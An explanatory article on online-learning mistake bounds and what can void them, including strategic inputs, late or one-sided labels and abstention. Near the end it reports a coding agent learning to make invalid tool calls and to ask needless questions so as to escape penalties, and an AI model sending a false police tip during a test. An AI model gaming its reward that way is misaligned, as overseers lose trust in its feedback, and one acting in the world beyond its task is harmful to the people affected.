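Suppose an operator wants to avoid shutdowns and can shift the recorded reading by up to 10 steps. The true band is 600 to 640, and the alarm currently covers exactly that range. When the machine reaches 635, the operator shifts the reading to 641 and the alarm stays silent. The engineer inspects the machine and reports that the alarm should have sounded. Later the machine reaches 641, nobody alters the reading, and the engineer reports "no alarm". The same recorded reading now has both labels, so no rule fits the records and the version space is empty, even though a single band describes the machine perfectly.

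Researchers call this problem *strategic classification*, and usually study it with people who want a favourable decision, such as loan applicants. Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues (2020), in *The Strategic Perceptron*, show that it can defeat the perceptron, a classic learner with a finite mistake bound. The perceptron gives each feature a weight, approves an applicant whose weighted total is at least zero, and adjusts the weights after each mistake. In their example, each applicant has two features and can move by a distance of up to 0.5 to obtain approval:

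1. Applicant A, who is unqualified, has features (−1, 0). The weights start at zero, so the perceptron approves A. It then subtracts A's features, and the weights become (1, 0).
2. Applicant B, who is qualified, has features (0, −1). The total is 0, and the perceptron correctly approves B.
3. Applicant C, who is unqualified, has features (−0.5, −1) but moves to (0, −1) and now looks identical to B. The perceptron approves C, learns that this was wrong and changes the weights to (1, 1).
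4. B arrives again. The total is −1, and the boundary is about 0.71 away, too far for B to reach. The perceptron rejects B, learns that this was wrong and returns to (1, 0).

If C and B keep arriving in turn, every decision from step 3 onwards is wrong. Yet weights of (1, 0.5) would judge all three applicants correctly, because B could move just far enough to win approval and the other two could not. The perceptron never reaches a stable set of correct weights because C's behaviour depends on the current weights. Ahmadi and colleagues give a modified perceptron with a finite mistake bound. Their version sets a stricter standard for approval and corrects for the distance applicants may have moved.

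The halving algorithm is no safer, because it can err in every round even though a perfect rule exists, as Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2023) show in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*. They describe the possible alterations as a network in which each set of features is linked to at most Δ others. Their repaired algorithm has a mistake bound proportional to Δ × ln |H|. If an operator can move the reading up to 10 steps either way, Δ is 20 and the product is about 263 before any constant factor. The paper also gives cases in which no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than Δ − 1 mistakes, even when the number of rules is only proportional to Δ.

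*Strategic Littlestone Dimension* (Ahmadi, Yang and Zhang, 2024) gives the exact optimal mistake bound for any class and network of alterations, provided that some rule in the class is always right once people have responded to it. For the operator above, that rule is to sound the alarm from 590 to 650. The operator can move any harmless reading out of this range, but nobody can move a dangerous one out. An alarm range wider than the dangerous range can therefore be correct in use, even though it includes harmless readings.

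A cruder method is to deploy one rule at a time and discard it after its first mistake. The mistakes end once the learner deploys a rule that is always right under alteration. *Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation* (2023) notes that the method gives a bound proportional to the number of rules, whereas halving would normally give one proportional to the logarithm of that number. For the alarm, the limit would be 523,776 mistakes, about a year's worth of readings.

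Altered inputs and wrong labels can occur together, and bounds for altered inputs alone may then fail. In *The Active and Noise-Tolerant Strategic Perceptron*, Balcan and Beyhaghi (2025) handle both for rules that split the inputs with a flat boundary. However, they bound only the mistakes beyond those of the best rule, and they assume that people's true features are uniformly random. If a predictor's users could gain by altering their inputs, an assessor should ask what they can change, by how much, and whether the theorem allows for it.

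### Rules that allow more than one answer

Some uncertainty is part of the situation and no larger class will remove it. Near the edge of a dangerous band, for example, inspections may come back either way. Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, weakens the assumption to cover such cases. A rule may allow several labels for an input, and the learner may predict several. If h(x) is the set of labels that the true rule allows for input x, α is the learner's prediction and y is the label that arrives, the prediction is correct when

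y ∈ α ⊆ h(x)

So the prediction must include the label that arrives and leave out any label that the true rule excludes. A learner can't succeed by always answering "either", because that answer is a mistake wherever the true rule allows only one label.

Kosoy proves that, depending on the class, the best possible number of mistakes over N rounds then either stays below a fixed number, grows roughly as √N, or grows in proportion to N. Even a fixed limit can be much higher than in the ordinary setting. Suppose each rule requires an alarm at exactly one of the 1,023 steps and allows either label at every other step. There are 1,023 such rules, and the best possible bound is 1,022, whereas 1,023 rules in the ordinary setting would give a bound of at most 9. The bound is so high because a learner that predicts "alarm" alone and sees the label "no alarm" rules out only the rule for that step.

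The weaker assumption also makes mistakes harder to see. If the learner answers "either" where only "alarm" was allowed, the label "alarm" arrives and is consistent with that answer, so nobody can count the mistakes from the records. The true rule must still belong to the class, and Kosoy leaves the case where it doesn't to other work.

### How a failure shows in the records

An engineer can test this assumption for the alarm by putting past records in order of their readings. If a "no alarm" record falls between two "alarm" records, or has the same reading as one, no single band fits them all.

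The assumption is false if, while the system is running, the version space becomes empty or the system makes mistake number M + 1, which is the nineteenth for the alarm. With halving, the version space empties by the nineteenth mistake at the latest, because 523,777 / 2¹⁹ is less than 1. It may empty much sooner. On the cycle of 512, 800 and 900, it empties after three readings and one mistake. An assessor should therefore ask for a count of mistakes and, if the system has a version space, a monitor on it.

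For a large neural network, nobody can list the settings that still fit the data, so the only way to test the assumption that some setting is always right is to check whether the number of mistakes exceeds the bound. If the bound comes from counting the network's possible settings, it is so large that this check could never refute the assumption in practice.

A count below M doesn't confirm the assumption. If the alarm has made five mistakes in a year, there may still be a second dangerous band in a part of the scale the machine hasn't reached. A non-empty version space is better evidence, because it proves that some rule in the class fits every label so far, but it doesn't show whether any rule in the class will also fit the labels still to come.

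Neither check can detect wrong labels that still fit a rule in the class. Suppose the true band is 600 to 640, but the engineer's test can't detect faults above 630. The labels then fit a band from 600 to 630 perfectly. The learner stays within 18 recorded mistakes, its version space never empties, and it eventually raises no alarm every time the machine reaches 635. The guarantee covers only agreement with the labels, so the assessor needs separate evidence that the inspections are right.

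Once the assumption has failed, the records can help identify the cause. If each reading has always had the same label, a class with more bands will fit the records. Extra bands won't help if some reading has had both labels. In that case, the rule has probably changed if the older labels disagree with the newer ones. If the two labels are mixed in time, the engineers should look for labelling errors, a missing input such as temperature, or someone altering the readings. The vendor should also specify what the alarm does when its version space empties, because the theorem doesn't cover any prediction the alarm makes after that.

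## Checking that the true answer arrives after every prediction

The guarantee of at most 18 mistakes also assumes that an engineer inspects the machine after every reading and reports whether the alarm should have sounded. That would be expensive for a sensor that takes a reading every minute. Reports might come days late, only after an alarm, or only after a breakdown. The bound is different in each case, and sometimes there is no bound.

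### An unreported mistake removes no rules

The halving argument holds only if every mistake removes rules, and the learner can't remove them until the true label arrives. If nobody reports a mistake, the learner repeats it whenever the same reading comes back, as a frozen model would.

Suppose a newly installed alarm monitors a machine whose true band is 600 to 640, and the machine settles at 620. Of the 523,777 rules, 250,480 contain 620, which is just under half, so the alarm stays silent. If nobody ever inspects the machine, the alarm makes 525,600 mistakes in a year and none of them is recorded. The system would look perfect to anyone who counted recorded mistakes or monitored the version space.

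The guarantee still holds for the readings that an engineer inspects, because those readings and their labels also form a realizable sequence. A learner that updates only on these readings makes at most 18 mistakes on them, regardless of the uninspected readings in between.

Random inspections extend the bound to the other readings. Suppose an engineer inspects the machine after each prediction with probability p, regardless of the reading and the prediction. The engineer then discovers each mistake with probability p. At most 18 mistakes are ever discovered, so the expected total number of mistakes is at most 18/p. If p is 1/20, the expected total is at most 360. If the probability of inspection varies between readings, p must be the lowest of those probabilities. For example, if engineers never inspect at night, p is zero and there is no guaranteed limit.

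### Late labels

With a delay of D rounds, the learner makes D more predictions before it receives the label for the current one. A simple way to handle this is to run D + 1 copies of the learner in turn. With a delay of 50, the first copy handles readings 1, 52, 103 and so on. By the time reading 52 arrives, the label for reading 1 has arrived too, so the copy never experiences a delay. Each copy receives a realizable sequence and makes at most M mistakes, which gives

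number of mistakes ≤ (D + 1) × M

For the alarm, a delay of 50 turns 18 into 51 × 18 = 918.

The copies waste information, because each one receives only one label in 51 and has to find the band by itself. With the halving algorithm, a single learner can instead apply each label when it arrives and keep the same bound. As with an alarm that is updated monthly, its mistakes fall into at most 18 windows, here of 51 rounds each.

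An adversary can again force the maximum number of mistakes by repeating each reading, here 51 times. Even if a deterministic learner varies its answers during each run of 51, the adversary can choose the label that makes at least 26 of them wrong, so no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than 468 mistakes.

Delay adds far fewer mistakes if the readings are i.i.d. The delayed learner is always in the state an undelayed learner would have been in D rounds earlier. Because the distribution doesn't change, a new reading is no more likely to cause a mistake than one from D rounds ago, so the delayed learner makes at most D + 18 mistakes on average. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) reports the same contrast for regret, which delay multiplies when the inputs are adversarial but only adds to when they are i.i.d.

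| Delay, at one reading a minute | Mistake bound for halving | Least that any deterministic learner can guarantee | Limit on the average, i.i.d. readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 minutes | 918 | at least 468 | 68 |
| 1 day | 25,938 | at least 12,978 | 1,458 |
| 1 week | 181,458 | at least 90,738 | 10,098 |
| 30 days | 777,618 | at least 388,818 | 43,218 |

With a delay of 30 days, the bound is vacuous for almost 18 months.

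Delays vary in practice, and using the longest one can make the mistake bound much larger than necessary. Joulani and colleagues create a new copy of the learner only when every existing copy is waiting for a label, so the number of copies is one more than the largest number of labels outstanding at any moment. If one inspection report takes a year and all the others arrive immediately, two copies are enough, and the bound is 36. Using the longest delay in the formula would give a bound of about 9.5 million.

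The paper also covers random delays with no upper limit. If the delays are independent and average 50 minutes, its formula gives an expected peak of at most about 129 outstanding labels over a year. That allows about 2,300 mistakes on average. The expected peak can keep rising slowly as the system runs, so the 2,300 figure isn't a mistake bound in the strict sense.

If a label never arrives, its copy stays occupied forever. If a steady share of labels goes missing, the number of copies grows without limit, and so does the bound.

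### Labels for only one kind of prediction

Joulani and colleagues assume that the delay doesn't depend on the prediction. With the alarm, it probably does, because an engineer who hears an alarm checks the machine, but nobody has a reason to check it otherwise. In the extreme case, labels arrive only after alarms.

Learning theorists call this *apple tasting*, because you find out whether an apple is good only by biting into it. A bank that approves a payment may later hear from a customer who disputes it, but if the bank blocks a payment and nobody follows it up, it never learns whether the payment was honest. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) gives two other examples. Users rarely check their spam folders. And if a court keeps someone in custody because a model predicts a new crime, nobody can observe whether that person would have committed one.

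Labels on approved payments can also be late. *Delay Complexity Dimension* (2026) studies batch learning with labels that may be late or missing, so it doesn't give a mistake bound.

If labels arrive only after alarms, the lowest mistake bound a deterministic learner can guarantee rises from 18 to 1,023. A cautious learner achieves this bound by sounding the alarm unless every surviving rule gives "no alarm". It never misses a dangerous reading, because the true rule always survives. All its mistakes are therefore false alarms. Each one shows that a reading is safe, so the learner never sounds the alarm for that reading again, and it can make at most 1,023 mistakes.

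No deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than 1,023 mistakes. Suppose the machine has no dangerous band, and each reading keeps coming back. If the learner never sounds the alarm at 620, it receives the same reports as it would if 620 were the only dangerous reading, and in that case it would miss the danger every time. To have any finite bound, it must therefore sound the alarm at least once at every reading on the scale, which means 1,023 false alarms on a harmless machine. Using the structure of the class gives the learner no better guarantee than memorising the scale.

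**Which classes have a finite bound.** Raman and colleagues show that the lowest achievable expected number of mistakes over T rounds grows in one of three ways. The condition that decides between them uses the adversary's tree of questions from the Littlestone dimension, except that a path stops once it contains w answers of "alarm". The *effective width* of a class is the smallest w for which these trees have bounded depth.

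| Effective width | Best expected number of mistakes over T rounds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | constant | any finite class |
| 2 or more, but finite | of order √T | one dangerous reading on an endless scale |
| infinite | of order T | a threshold on a continuous scale |

The middle row doesn't occur in ordinary online learning. Suppose a scale has infinitely many possible readings and only one is dangerous. A learner that sees the true answer after every prediction makes at most one mistake. If it sees the answer only after sounding an alarm, it has to trade missed dangers against false alarms. It can stay silent at each reading until that reading has come up √T times in T rounds, and then sound the alarm once. It then misses the danger at most √T times. It also gives at most √T false alarms, because each one requires √T appearances of the same reading. With one reading a minute for a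 year, the total is at most about 1,450 mistakes.

If instead every reading but one is dangerous, the learner can sound the alarm on every reading until it finds the safe one, and it makes at most one mistake. Both classes have a Littlestone dimension of 1, so an assessor can't tell from the dimension alone how many extra mistakes one-sided feedback will cause.

Any finite class is in the top row, but its constant can be enormous. With full feedback, the constant is at most the logarithm of the number of rules. With one-sided feedback, it can be as large as the number of rules minus one, which is useless for a neural network. Raman and colleagues also give a bound that is lower in the short term. For a randomised alarm, this bound is 18 + 2√(18T) expected mistakes, or about 340 on the first day, and it passes 1,023 after about ten days.

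Until recently, researchers had deterministic methods for learning from one-sided feedback only in a few special cases. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2024) gives a general method. For each surviving rule, the learner counts the rounds in which the rule predicted danger but the learner stayed silent. If that rule is the true one, the count equals the number of dangers missed so far. When a large share of the rules predicts danger, the learner sounds the alarm, because a false alarm would eliminate that whole share. When only a few do, the learner waits until their counts are high. The number of mistakes is at most of order √(dT log T), where d is the Littlestone dimension, and for some classes no deterministic learner can do better.

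Wrong labels cause far more mistakes in this setting. If up to 10 reports may be wrong, then 10 reports of "no alarm" at a reading aren't enough to prove that the reading is harmless. A deterministic learner needs 11 reports at every step of the scale, which adds up to 11,253 false alarms on a harmless machine, even if every report is right. With full feedback, the learner made at most 53 mistakes when up to 10 labels could be wrong. For classes in the middle row, Chase and Mehalel find that k wrong labels lead to about √(kT) mistakes for a deterministic learner and about k + √T for a randomised one. With 1,000 wrong labels in a year, that is roughly 23,000 mistakes for the deterministic learner and 1,700 for the randomised one, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

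Random inspections reduce the amount of checking here too. If engineers check every alarm and a random one in 20 silent readings, the limit of 360 expected mistakes applies. If they check fewer than about one in 57 silent readings, the cautious learner's limit of 1,023 mistakes is the better guarantee.

Another way is to let the learner choose the order of the inputs, as Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026) do in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*. Their practical example is a company that reads all its job applications and then decides whom to interview next. Suppose the alarm's engineers can set the machine to any reading during a trial, and they know that any dangerous band would be at least 41 steps wide. They sound the alarm at every 41st step and inspect the machine each time. This takes at most 24 tests, and any band that wide must contain one of the tested steps. If they find a dangerous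 reading, they move outwards from it one step at a time, with at most one false alarm at each edge, so they make at most 25 mistakes in total. If they couldn't control the order of the readings, knowing the band's minimum width would only lower the guaranteed maximum from 1,023 mistakes to 983.

Rules that allow more than one answer lead to the same three growth rates because, as Kosoy shows, any apple-tasting problem can become a problem with ambiguous labels that has the same best mistake bound.

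### Several acceptable answers

Generated text raises a different difficulty. A question may have many good answers, so a reference answer doesn't tell the learner whether its own, different answer was also good. Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David (2026), in *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, compare three kinds of feedback:

1. The learner receives one acceptable answer. Training data that pairs each prompt with a single written reply is of this kind.
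2. The learner also finds out whether its own answer was acceptable, as it might from a user.
3. The learner receives the full set of acceptable answers.

Suppose some rule in the class lists exactly the acceptable answers to every question. Then each kind of feedback has its own version of the Littlestone dimension, which gives the best possible mistake bound. For a finite class H, even the first kind of feedback is enough to guarantee at most log₂ |H| mistakes.

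A weighted vote limits the learner to log₂ |H| mistakes, where |H| is the number of rules. Every rule starts with a weight of 1, and the learner gives the answer whose supporting rules have the largest total weight. When an acceptable answer arrives, the learner discards every rule that excludes it and doubles the weight of each remaining rule that excludes the learner's own answer. Before doubling, the remaining rules weigh no more than the rules that supported the learner's answer, because that answer had the most support. Doubling adds no more than the weight of the rules that excluded the learner's answer, so the total never rises above |H|. The true rule is never discarded and its weight doubles with each mistake, so after M mistakes it weighs 2ᴹ, and M is at most log₂ |H|. With 1,024 rules, the learner makes at most 10 mistakes, although it may never find out which of its answers were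 wrong.

This guarantee can fail when no rule is always right. Pour and colleagues prove that regret under the first kind of feedback can then grow in proportion to the number of rounds, even with only three rules. Suppose a help desk has three standard replies, and each candidate rule says that a different pair of them is acceptable. The best rule is right for two-thirds of the questions. For the rest, the only acceptable reply is the one it excludes. Staff supply one acceptable reply to each question, and all three replies come up equally often, in random order, so the records look the same whichever rule is best. Averaged over the three possibilities, any learner is wrong on 4,000 of 9,000 questions, compared with 3,000 for the best rule, and the gap grows in proportion to the number of questions.

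If users also reported whether the learner's reply was acceptable, the learner could solve this by trying each reply many times. In general, Pour and colleagues show that this second kind of feedback limits regret to the order of √(T log T) for a fixed class with a finite dimension. With the third kind, regret stays below a constant for various classes.

They set aside a fourth kind because its feedback is so weak: the learner finds out only whether its answer was acceptable. If only one of N possible answers is right, the learner can be wrong N − 1 times on the same question. For a ten-word reply from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, N is 10⁴⁰. An assessor who hears that a text generator "learns from user feedback" should check whether users ever supply the right answer or only reject wrong ones.

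### A code editor that learns from its users

The code editor Cursor retrains its Tab model on this kind of signal. The model suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, Cursor, September 2025) describes a simplified version in which the model receives a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 when it suggests nothing. Training for the highest average reward then leads it to show a suggestion when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on possible jumps to other parts of the code.

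Releasing a new version of Tab and collecting the data for the next one takes 1.5 to 2 hours. That is fast for a large model, but Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so 25 to 33 million requests arrive in that time. If a learner with a mistake bound of 18 had a delay that long, its bound would be at least 450 million, which is more than a day's requests.

Cursor doesn't offer a mistake bound for Tab, and if it did, a programmer's acceptance of a suggestion would be a poor substitute for the true label. The programmer may accept code with a bug that nobody notices for months, or reject correct code because they had a different design in mind. When the model shows nothing, it has no acceptance or rejection to learn from, as in apple tasting.

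The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying the two (0.79 × 1.28) gives about 1.01, so for the same number of requests, programmers would accept about as many suggestions as before and see far fewer unwanted ones. These figures don't measure whether the accepted code was correct more often.

A model can also learn to avoid feedback. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes two examples in Composer, Cursor's coding agent, which the company updates as often as every five hours. The developers originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Because discarded examples brought no penalty, the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. The developers fixed this by counting those calls as failures.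 Later the model began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The developers noticed that it was editing less and changed the reward.

If a predictor's output affects whether a label arrives, training can push its mistakes towards the cases that nobody labels. This is a worse problem for a mistake bound than labels that go missing at random.

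### A mistake that nobody reported for two months

In July 2026, during a test on randomly selected web pages, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved killing to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam and never reached an officer, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic found it in its own test logs on September 28, 72 days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police learned of it from Anthropic in October. The authorities criticised the company for the delay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

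Claude Haiku 4.5 has no mistake bound, but the case shows how a label can fail to arrive. The spam marking was correct, but it hid the mistake from the people most likely to report it. If the alarm's labels took 72 days to arrive, its bound would be about 1.9 million mistakes, which is about as many readings as it takes in three and a half years.

### Questions to ask about the labels

1. **Who supplies them?** An engineer who inspects the machine can give the true answer. A click, an acceptance or the absence of a complaint is a substitute, and the vendor should have measured how often it agrees with the true answer. The assessor should also ask whether the predictor's output can affect which cases get a label.
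2. **How late are they?** The useful figure is the largest number of predictions that have been waiting for a label at the same time. An average delay can hide a long backlog.
3. **Which predictions get one?** The vendor should be able to count labels separately for each kind of prediction. Engineers can also test the reporting by simulating faults that the alarm is known to miss. If 40 out of 100 such misses come back as reported mistakes, the expected total for the alarm is about 18/0.4 = 45, provided that every real mistake is at least as likely to be reported as a simulated one.
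4. **How often are they wrong?** A second engineer should repeat a random sample of inspections without knowing the first result. The sample should include cases in which the alarm and the first engineer agreed, because both may have been wrong.

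## Working out when the mistakes can happen

Even when every condition of the theorem holds, the bound of 18 doesn't limit when the alarm's mistakes can happen. An adversary can choose the inputs in this model, so, as *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) puts it, "there is no bound on when the last mistake might be made". The eighteenth mistake could come on the first day or in the fortieth year.

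### A million correct answers and then a mistake

Suppose a system screens 20-bit codes. Exactly one of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible codes is dangerous, and nobody knows which. A learner that answers "safe" until it is wrong has a mistake bound of 1. If each code arrives once and the dangerous one comes last, the learner gives 1,048,575 correct answers and then makes its one mistake on the dangerous code. Until then, its answers are identical to those of a broken device that always prints "safe".

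A long record without mistakes doesn't by itself reduce the number of mistakes still allowed. After a million different safe codes, 48,576 candidates remain and the learner can still make one mistake. The allowance drops to zero only when a single candidate is left, so it never drops to zero if the same thousand safe codes keep recurring.

The alarm behaves in the same way. Suppose the machine idles at reading 100 for a year, and the halving algorithm correctly predicts "no alarm" 525,600 times. The first label rules out the 92,400 bands that contain 100, and the other 525,599 labels rule out nothing more. Every band between 101 and 1,023 is still possible, so the learner faces the original problem on a scale of 923 steps. Daga and Ramu's formula gives 18 for that scale too, so an adversary can still force all 18 mistakes after a year without one.

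Each mistake reduces the number that can still happen. Once the code screener has erred, the dangerous code has been identified and the screener can't err again. Once the alarm has erred 18 times, only one band is left, so it can't err again either. A record with mistakes in it can therefore be better evidence about the future than a clean one. The number of correct predictions so far doesn't limit future mistakes, so the assessor should ask how many rules still fit the labels. The base-2 logarithm of that number, rounded down, is the limit on the mistakes still to come.

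Someone who knows the dangerous code can save it for the moment when a mistake would do the most harm. The code can also be absent from a trial by chance. If it turns up independently about once in ten million checks, a trial of a million checks has a 90% chance of missing it.

### Knowing that the last mistake has passed

A learner might at least be able to announce that it has finished making mistakes. Wu and Santhanam (2020), in *Prediction with eventual almost sure guarantees*, study this for inputs from an unknown random source. They distinguish a learner that is certain to make only finitely many errors from one that can also announce, with a chosen level of confidence, a point after which it will make no more. Any problem that allows the announcement also allows a finite number of errors, but the announcement needs extra conditions. It is possible if the candidate sources divide into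 a list of groups with two properties:

1. Within each group, there is a fixed time after which further errors are unlikely, whichever source in the group is the true one.
2. The data eventually show whether the true source belongs to the group.

For i.i.d. data, Wu and Santhanam prove that the announcement is impossible without such a list.

The alarm can make its announcement once only one rule is left. If the true band is 600 to 640, the labels "no alarm" at 599 and 641 and "alarm" at 600 and 640 are enough. But if the machine never reaches those four readings, the alarm can never make the announcement, even if it makes no more mistakes. Engineers who can set the machine to any reading can get the announcement sooner by testing readings on which the remaining rules disagree.

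### Certainty about a single prediction

Some of the learner's answers can be known to be correct before learning ends. If every rule in the version space gives the same label for an input, that label must be correct, because the true rule is one of them.

After the four readings in the first table (512, 620, 700 and 630), 7,560 bands survive. Each starts between 513 and 620 and ends between 630 and 699, so all of them contain the readings from 620 to 630, and none contains a reading of 512 or below or of 700 or above. The alarm's answer is therefore certain for 847 of the 1,023 readings. It can make at most 12 more mistakes, all on readings between 513 and 619 or between 631 and 699.

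The version space shows where on the scale the next mistake could happen, so the operator can send an engineer whenever the machine enters one of those two ranges. This is often more useful than the bound itself, which doesn't show when the mistake will happen.

This certainty requires realizability. When the machine had two dangerous bands and the alarm's class contained only single bands, all 60,000 rules that survived the first two readings wrongly classified 700 as safe. A wrong label can cause the same kind of error. A false certificate is indistinguishable from a true one until the version space is empty.

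A large neural network doesn't keep a list of surviving rules, and its confidence score can't replace such a list. The score comes from a single setting of the parameters and doesn't show whether other settings that fit equally well would make different predictions.

### Learners that may abstain but not guess

Li and colleagues built a whole model of learning on this kind of certainty and called it KWIK, for "knows what it knows". A KWIK learner may abstain, which means that it answers "I don't know", but it may not answer wrongly. The protocol is as follows:

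1. The environment picks the true rule from a class that the learner knows.
2. In each round, the environment picks any input it likes.
3. The learner answers or abstains. A wrong answer makes the whole run a failure, and the probability of a failed run must stay below a small limit set in advance.
4. If the learner abstained, it sees the true label, possibly with random noise.
5. The total number of abstentions must stay below a fixed bound.

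The simplest general method is the *enumeration algorithm*, which works for finite classes and labels without noise. It answers when all the rules that fit every label so far agree, and abstains otherwise. When these rules disagree, at least one is wrong, so each abstention removes at least one rule, and the algorithm abstains at most |H| − 1 times.

For the code screener, that is 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 abstentions in place of one mistake, and no KWIK learner that must always be right can guarantee fewer. Any new code could be the dangerous one, so the screener has to abstain on each until only one candidate is left. At one new code a minute, it would abstain on every code for almost two years.

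The number of abstentions depends more on the class than on the number of inputs. Li and colleagues give the example of a bar where a fight breaks out whenever a certain troublemaker is present, unless a certain peacemaker is there too. With 20 regulars, there are again 2²⁰ possible groups of customers, but only 20 × 19 = 380 ways to choose the troublemaker and the peacemaker, so the enumeration algorithm abstains at most 379 times.

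For the alarm, the counting argument gives a limit of 523,776 abstentions, but memorising the labels lowers it to 1,023. The limit can't go lower because, on a harmless machine, the learner has to check every reading once, as it does when labels arrive only after alarms.

A KWIK learner needs labels only when it abstains. An alarm of this kind would need at most 1,023 inspections in its lifetime, whereas the mistake bound of 18 assumes an inspection after every reading. If labels are expensive, such an alarm may be a better option than it first appears.

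If a KWIK learner is always right when it answers, making it guess instead of abstaining turns it into a learner whose mistake bound is no higher than its original abstention bound. Converting a learner with a mistake bound into a KWIK learner can make the bound exponentially larger. Suppose an alarm should sound only when every condition in some unknown subset of 40 yes-or-no conditions holds. A learner that guesses "no alarm" when uncertain makes at most 41 mistakes, but according to Li and colleagues, a KWIK learner may have to abstain a number of times proportional to 2²⁰.

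The bound on abstentions doesn't limit when they happen either. A KWIK alarm can work for years without abstaining and then abstain at 3 a.m. But unlike most mistakes, an abstention is visible when it happens, so an operator can plan for it by keeping an engineer on call or by stopping the machine until someone has looked at it.

### Trading abstentions for a few mistakes

The code screener shows how much a single permitted mistake can be worth, since it replaces more than a million abstentions. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, work out the exchange for any finite class. If the learner may make up to k mistakes, it needs at most

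(k + 1) × |H|^(1/(k+1)) abstentions.

The method compares how many rules in the version space predict each label. If the smaller group is large, the learner abstains, because the true label will remove many rules whichever label it is. Otherwise, the learner predicts the majority label, because a mistake would leave only the few rules in the smaller group.

For the alarm with two permitted mistakes, the learner starts with 523,777 rules and abstains if the smaller camp has more than about 6,498 of them. Each abstention removes at least that many, so there can be at most about 81 before the first mistake. That mistake leaves no more than about 6,498 rules. The learner then lowers its threshold to about 81 rules, which again allows at most about 81 abstentions. A second mistake leaves at most about 81 rules. The learner then answers only when they all agree, so it abstains at most about 81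 more times. In total, it can abstain at most about 242 times.

Sayedi and colleagues point out that this is the puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. With one egg, you have to try every floor in turn. With two, you can skip floors until the first egg breaks, so a 100-floor building takes at most 14 drops.

Their formula isn't the best possible. Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, give an optimal deterministic learner. For each input, it works out how many more mistakes and abstentions an adversary could force after each of its three possible responses, and it chooses the response with the lowest number. For a finite class, the total of mistakes and abstentions is at most the largest t for which

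C(t, 0) + C(t, 1) + … + C(t, k + 1) ≤ |H|

where C(t, i) again counts the ways to choose i rounds out of t. Applied to the alarm, the two results give these limits:

| Mistakes allowed | Abstentions, Sayedi and colleagues | Mistakes and abstentions together, Zhang and Chaudhuri |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 242 | 146 |
| 3 | about 108 | 60 |
| 5 | about 54 | 28 |
| 10 | about 36 | 19 |

The alarm needs up to 1,023 abstentions if no mistakes are allowed, and none if 18 are allowed. Lowering the limit from 18 mistakes to 10 raises the maximum total of mistakes and abstentions only from 18 to 19. Lowering the limit from 10 to 5 adds another 9 to that total, and lowering it from 5 to 2 adds another 118. An assessor who can tolerate a few mistakes should therefore be wary of a requirement for none.

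Both general methods must track every surviving rule, which is impractical for large classes. Sayedi and colleagues also give fast methods for particular classes. Suppose a control panel has 20 warning lights, and the machine is in danger whenever any light in some unknown subset is on. There are 2²⁰ possible subsets, but the learner only has to sort the lights into dangerous, harmless and undecided. It predicts danger if any light already sorted as dangerous is on, and safety if every light that is on has been sorted as harmless. Otherwise, it abstains if exactly one undecided light is on, and predicts danger if two or more are. Each abstention settles one light, and each mistake shows that at least two undecided lights are harmless. The learner therefore makes at most 10 mistakes, and at most 20 mistakes and abstentions combined, which matches the standard mistake bound for this class without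 abstention.

### Abstaining when no rule is always right

Zhang and Chaudhuri also study labels that disagree with the best rule on up to l inputs. They show that a learner allowed fewer than l mistakes may then have to abstain without limit, even if the class contains only one rule.

To see why, suppose the only rule is "never alarm", the scale has infinitely many readings, and up to l of them are exceptions. The adversary presents a new reading each time. If the learner predicts "no alarm", the adversary makes that reading an exception. If the learner abstains, the label is "no alarm" and the learner learns only about that reading. Once the learner has made all its permitted mistakes, at least one exception may remain, so it must abstain on every new reading.

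If the learner may make at least l mistakes, finite classes have a finite bound again. The total of mistakes and abstentions is at most

e(k + 1) × |H|^(1/(k+1−l))

where e is about 2.718. For an alarm with one exceptional reading and five permitted mistakes, this is about 227. On the alarm's own scale, memorising still works with at most 1,023 abstentions, provided that each reading always has the same label. A KWIK vendor's claim of "no mistakes" therefore needs the same evidence about the labels and the class as a mistake bound does.

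### Abstaining when someone inserts inputs

Abstention can also help where no finite mistake bound exists, as when the rule to be learned is a band on a continuous scale. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, study a stream of i.i.d. inputs into which an adversary can insert any number of others. All the labels follow one rule in the class. Mistakes count on every input, but abstentions count only on the i.i.d. ones. Yu and Blanchard have in mind systems for tasks like medical diagnosis or content moderation, where an abstention triggers human review or a cautious default.

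Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, give close to the best possible limits. Their results depend on the *VC dimension* d, the largest number of inputs that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. For a single band, d is 2. If the learner knows the distribution of ordinary inputs, then over T rounds and for any positive number β that the designer picks,

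mistakes ≤ d × ln(1 + β) / ln(4/3) and expected abstentions on ordinary inputs ≤ 2T/β.

If β equals T, a continuous-scale alarm makes at most 91 mistakes in a year of 525,600 readings and, on average, abstains on at most two ordinary readings. The limit on mistakes holds in every run, whatever the adversary inserts, but it rises slowly with T.

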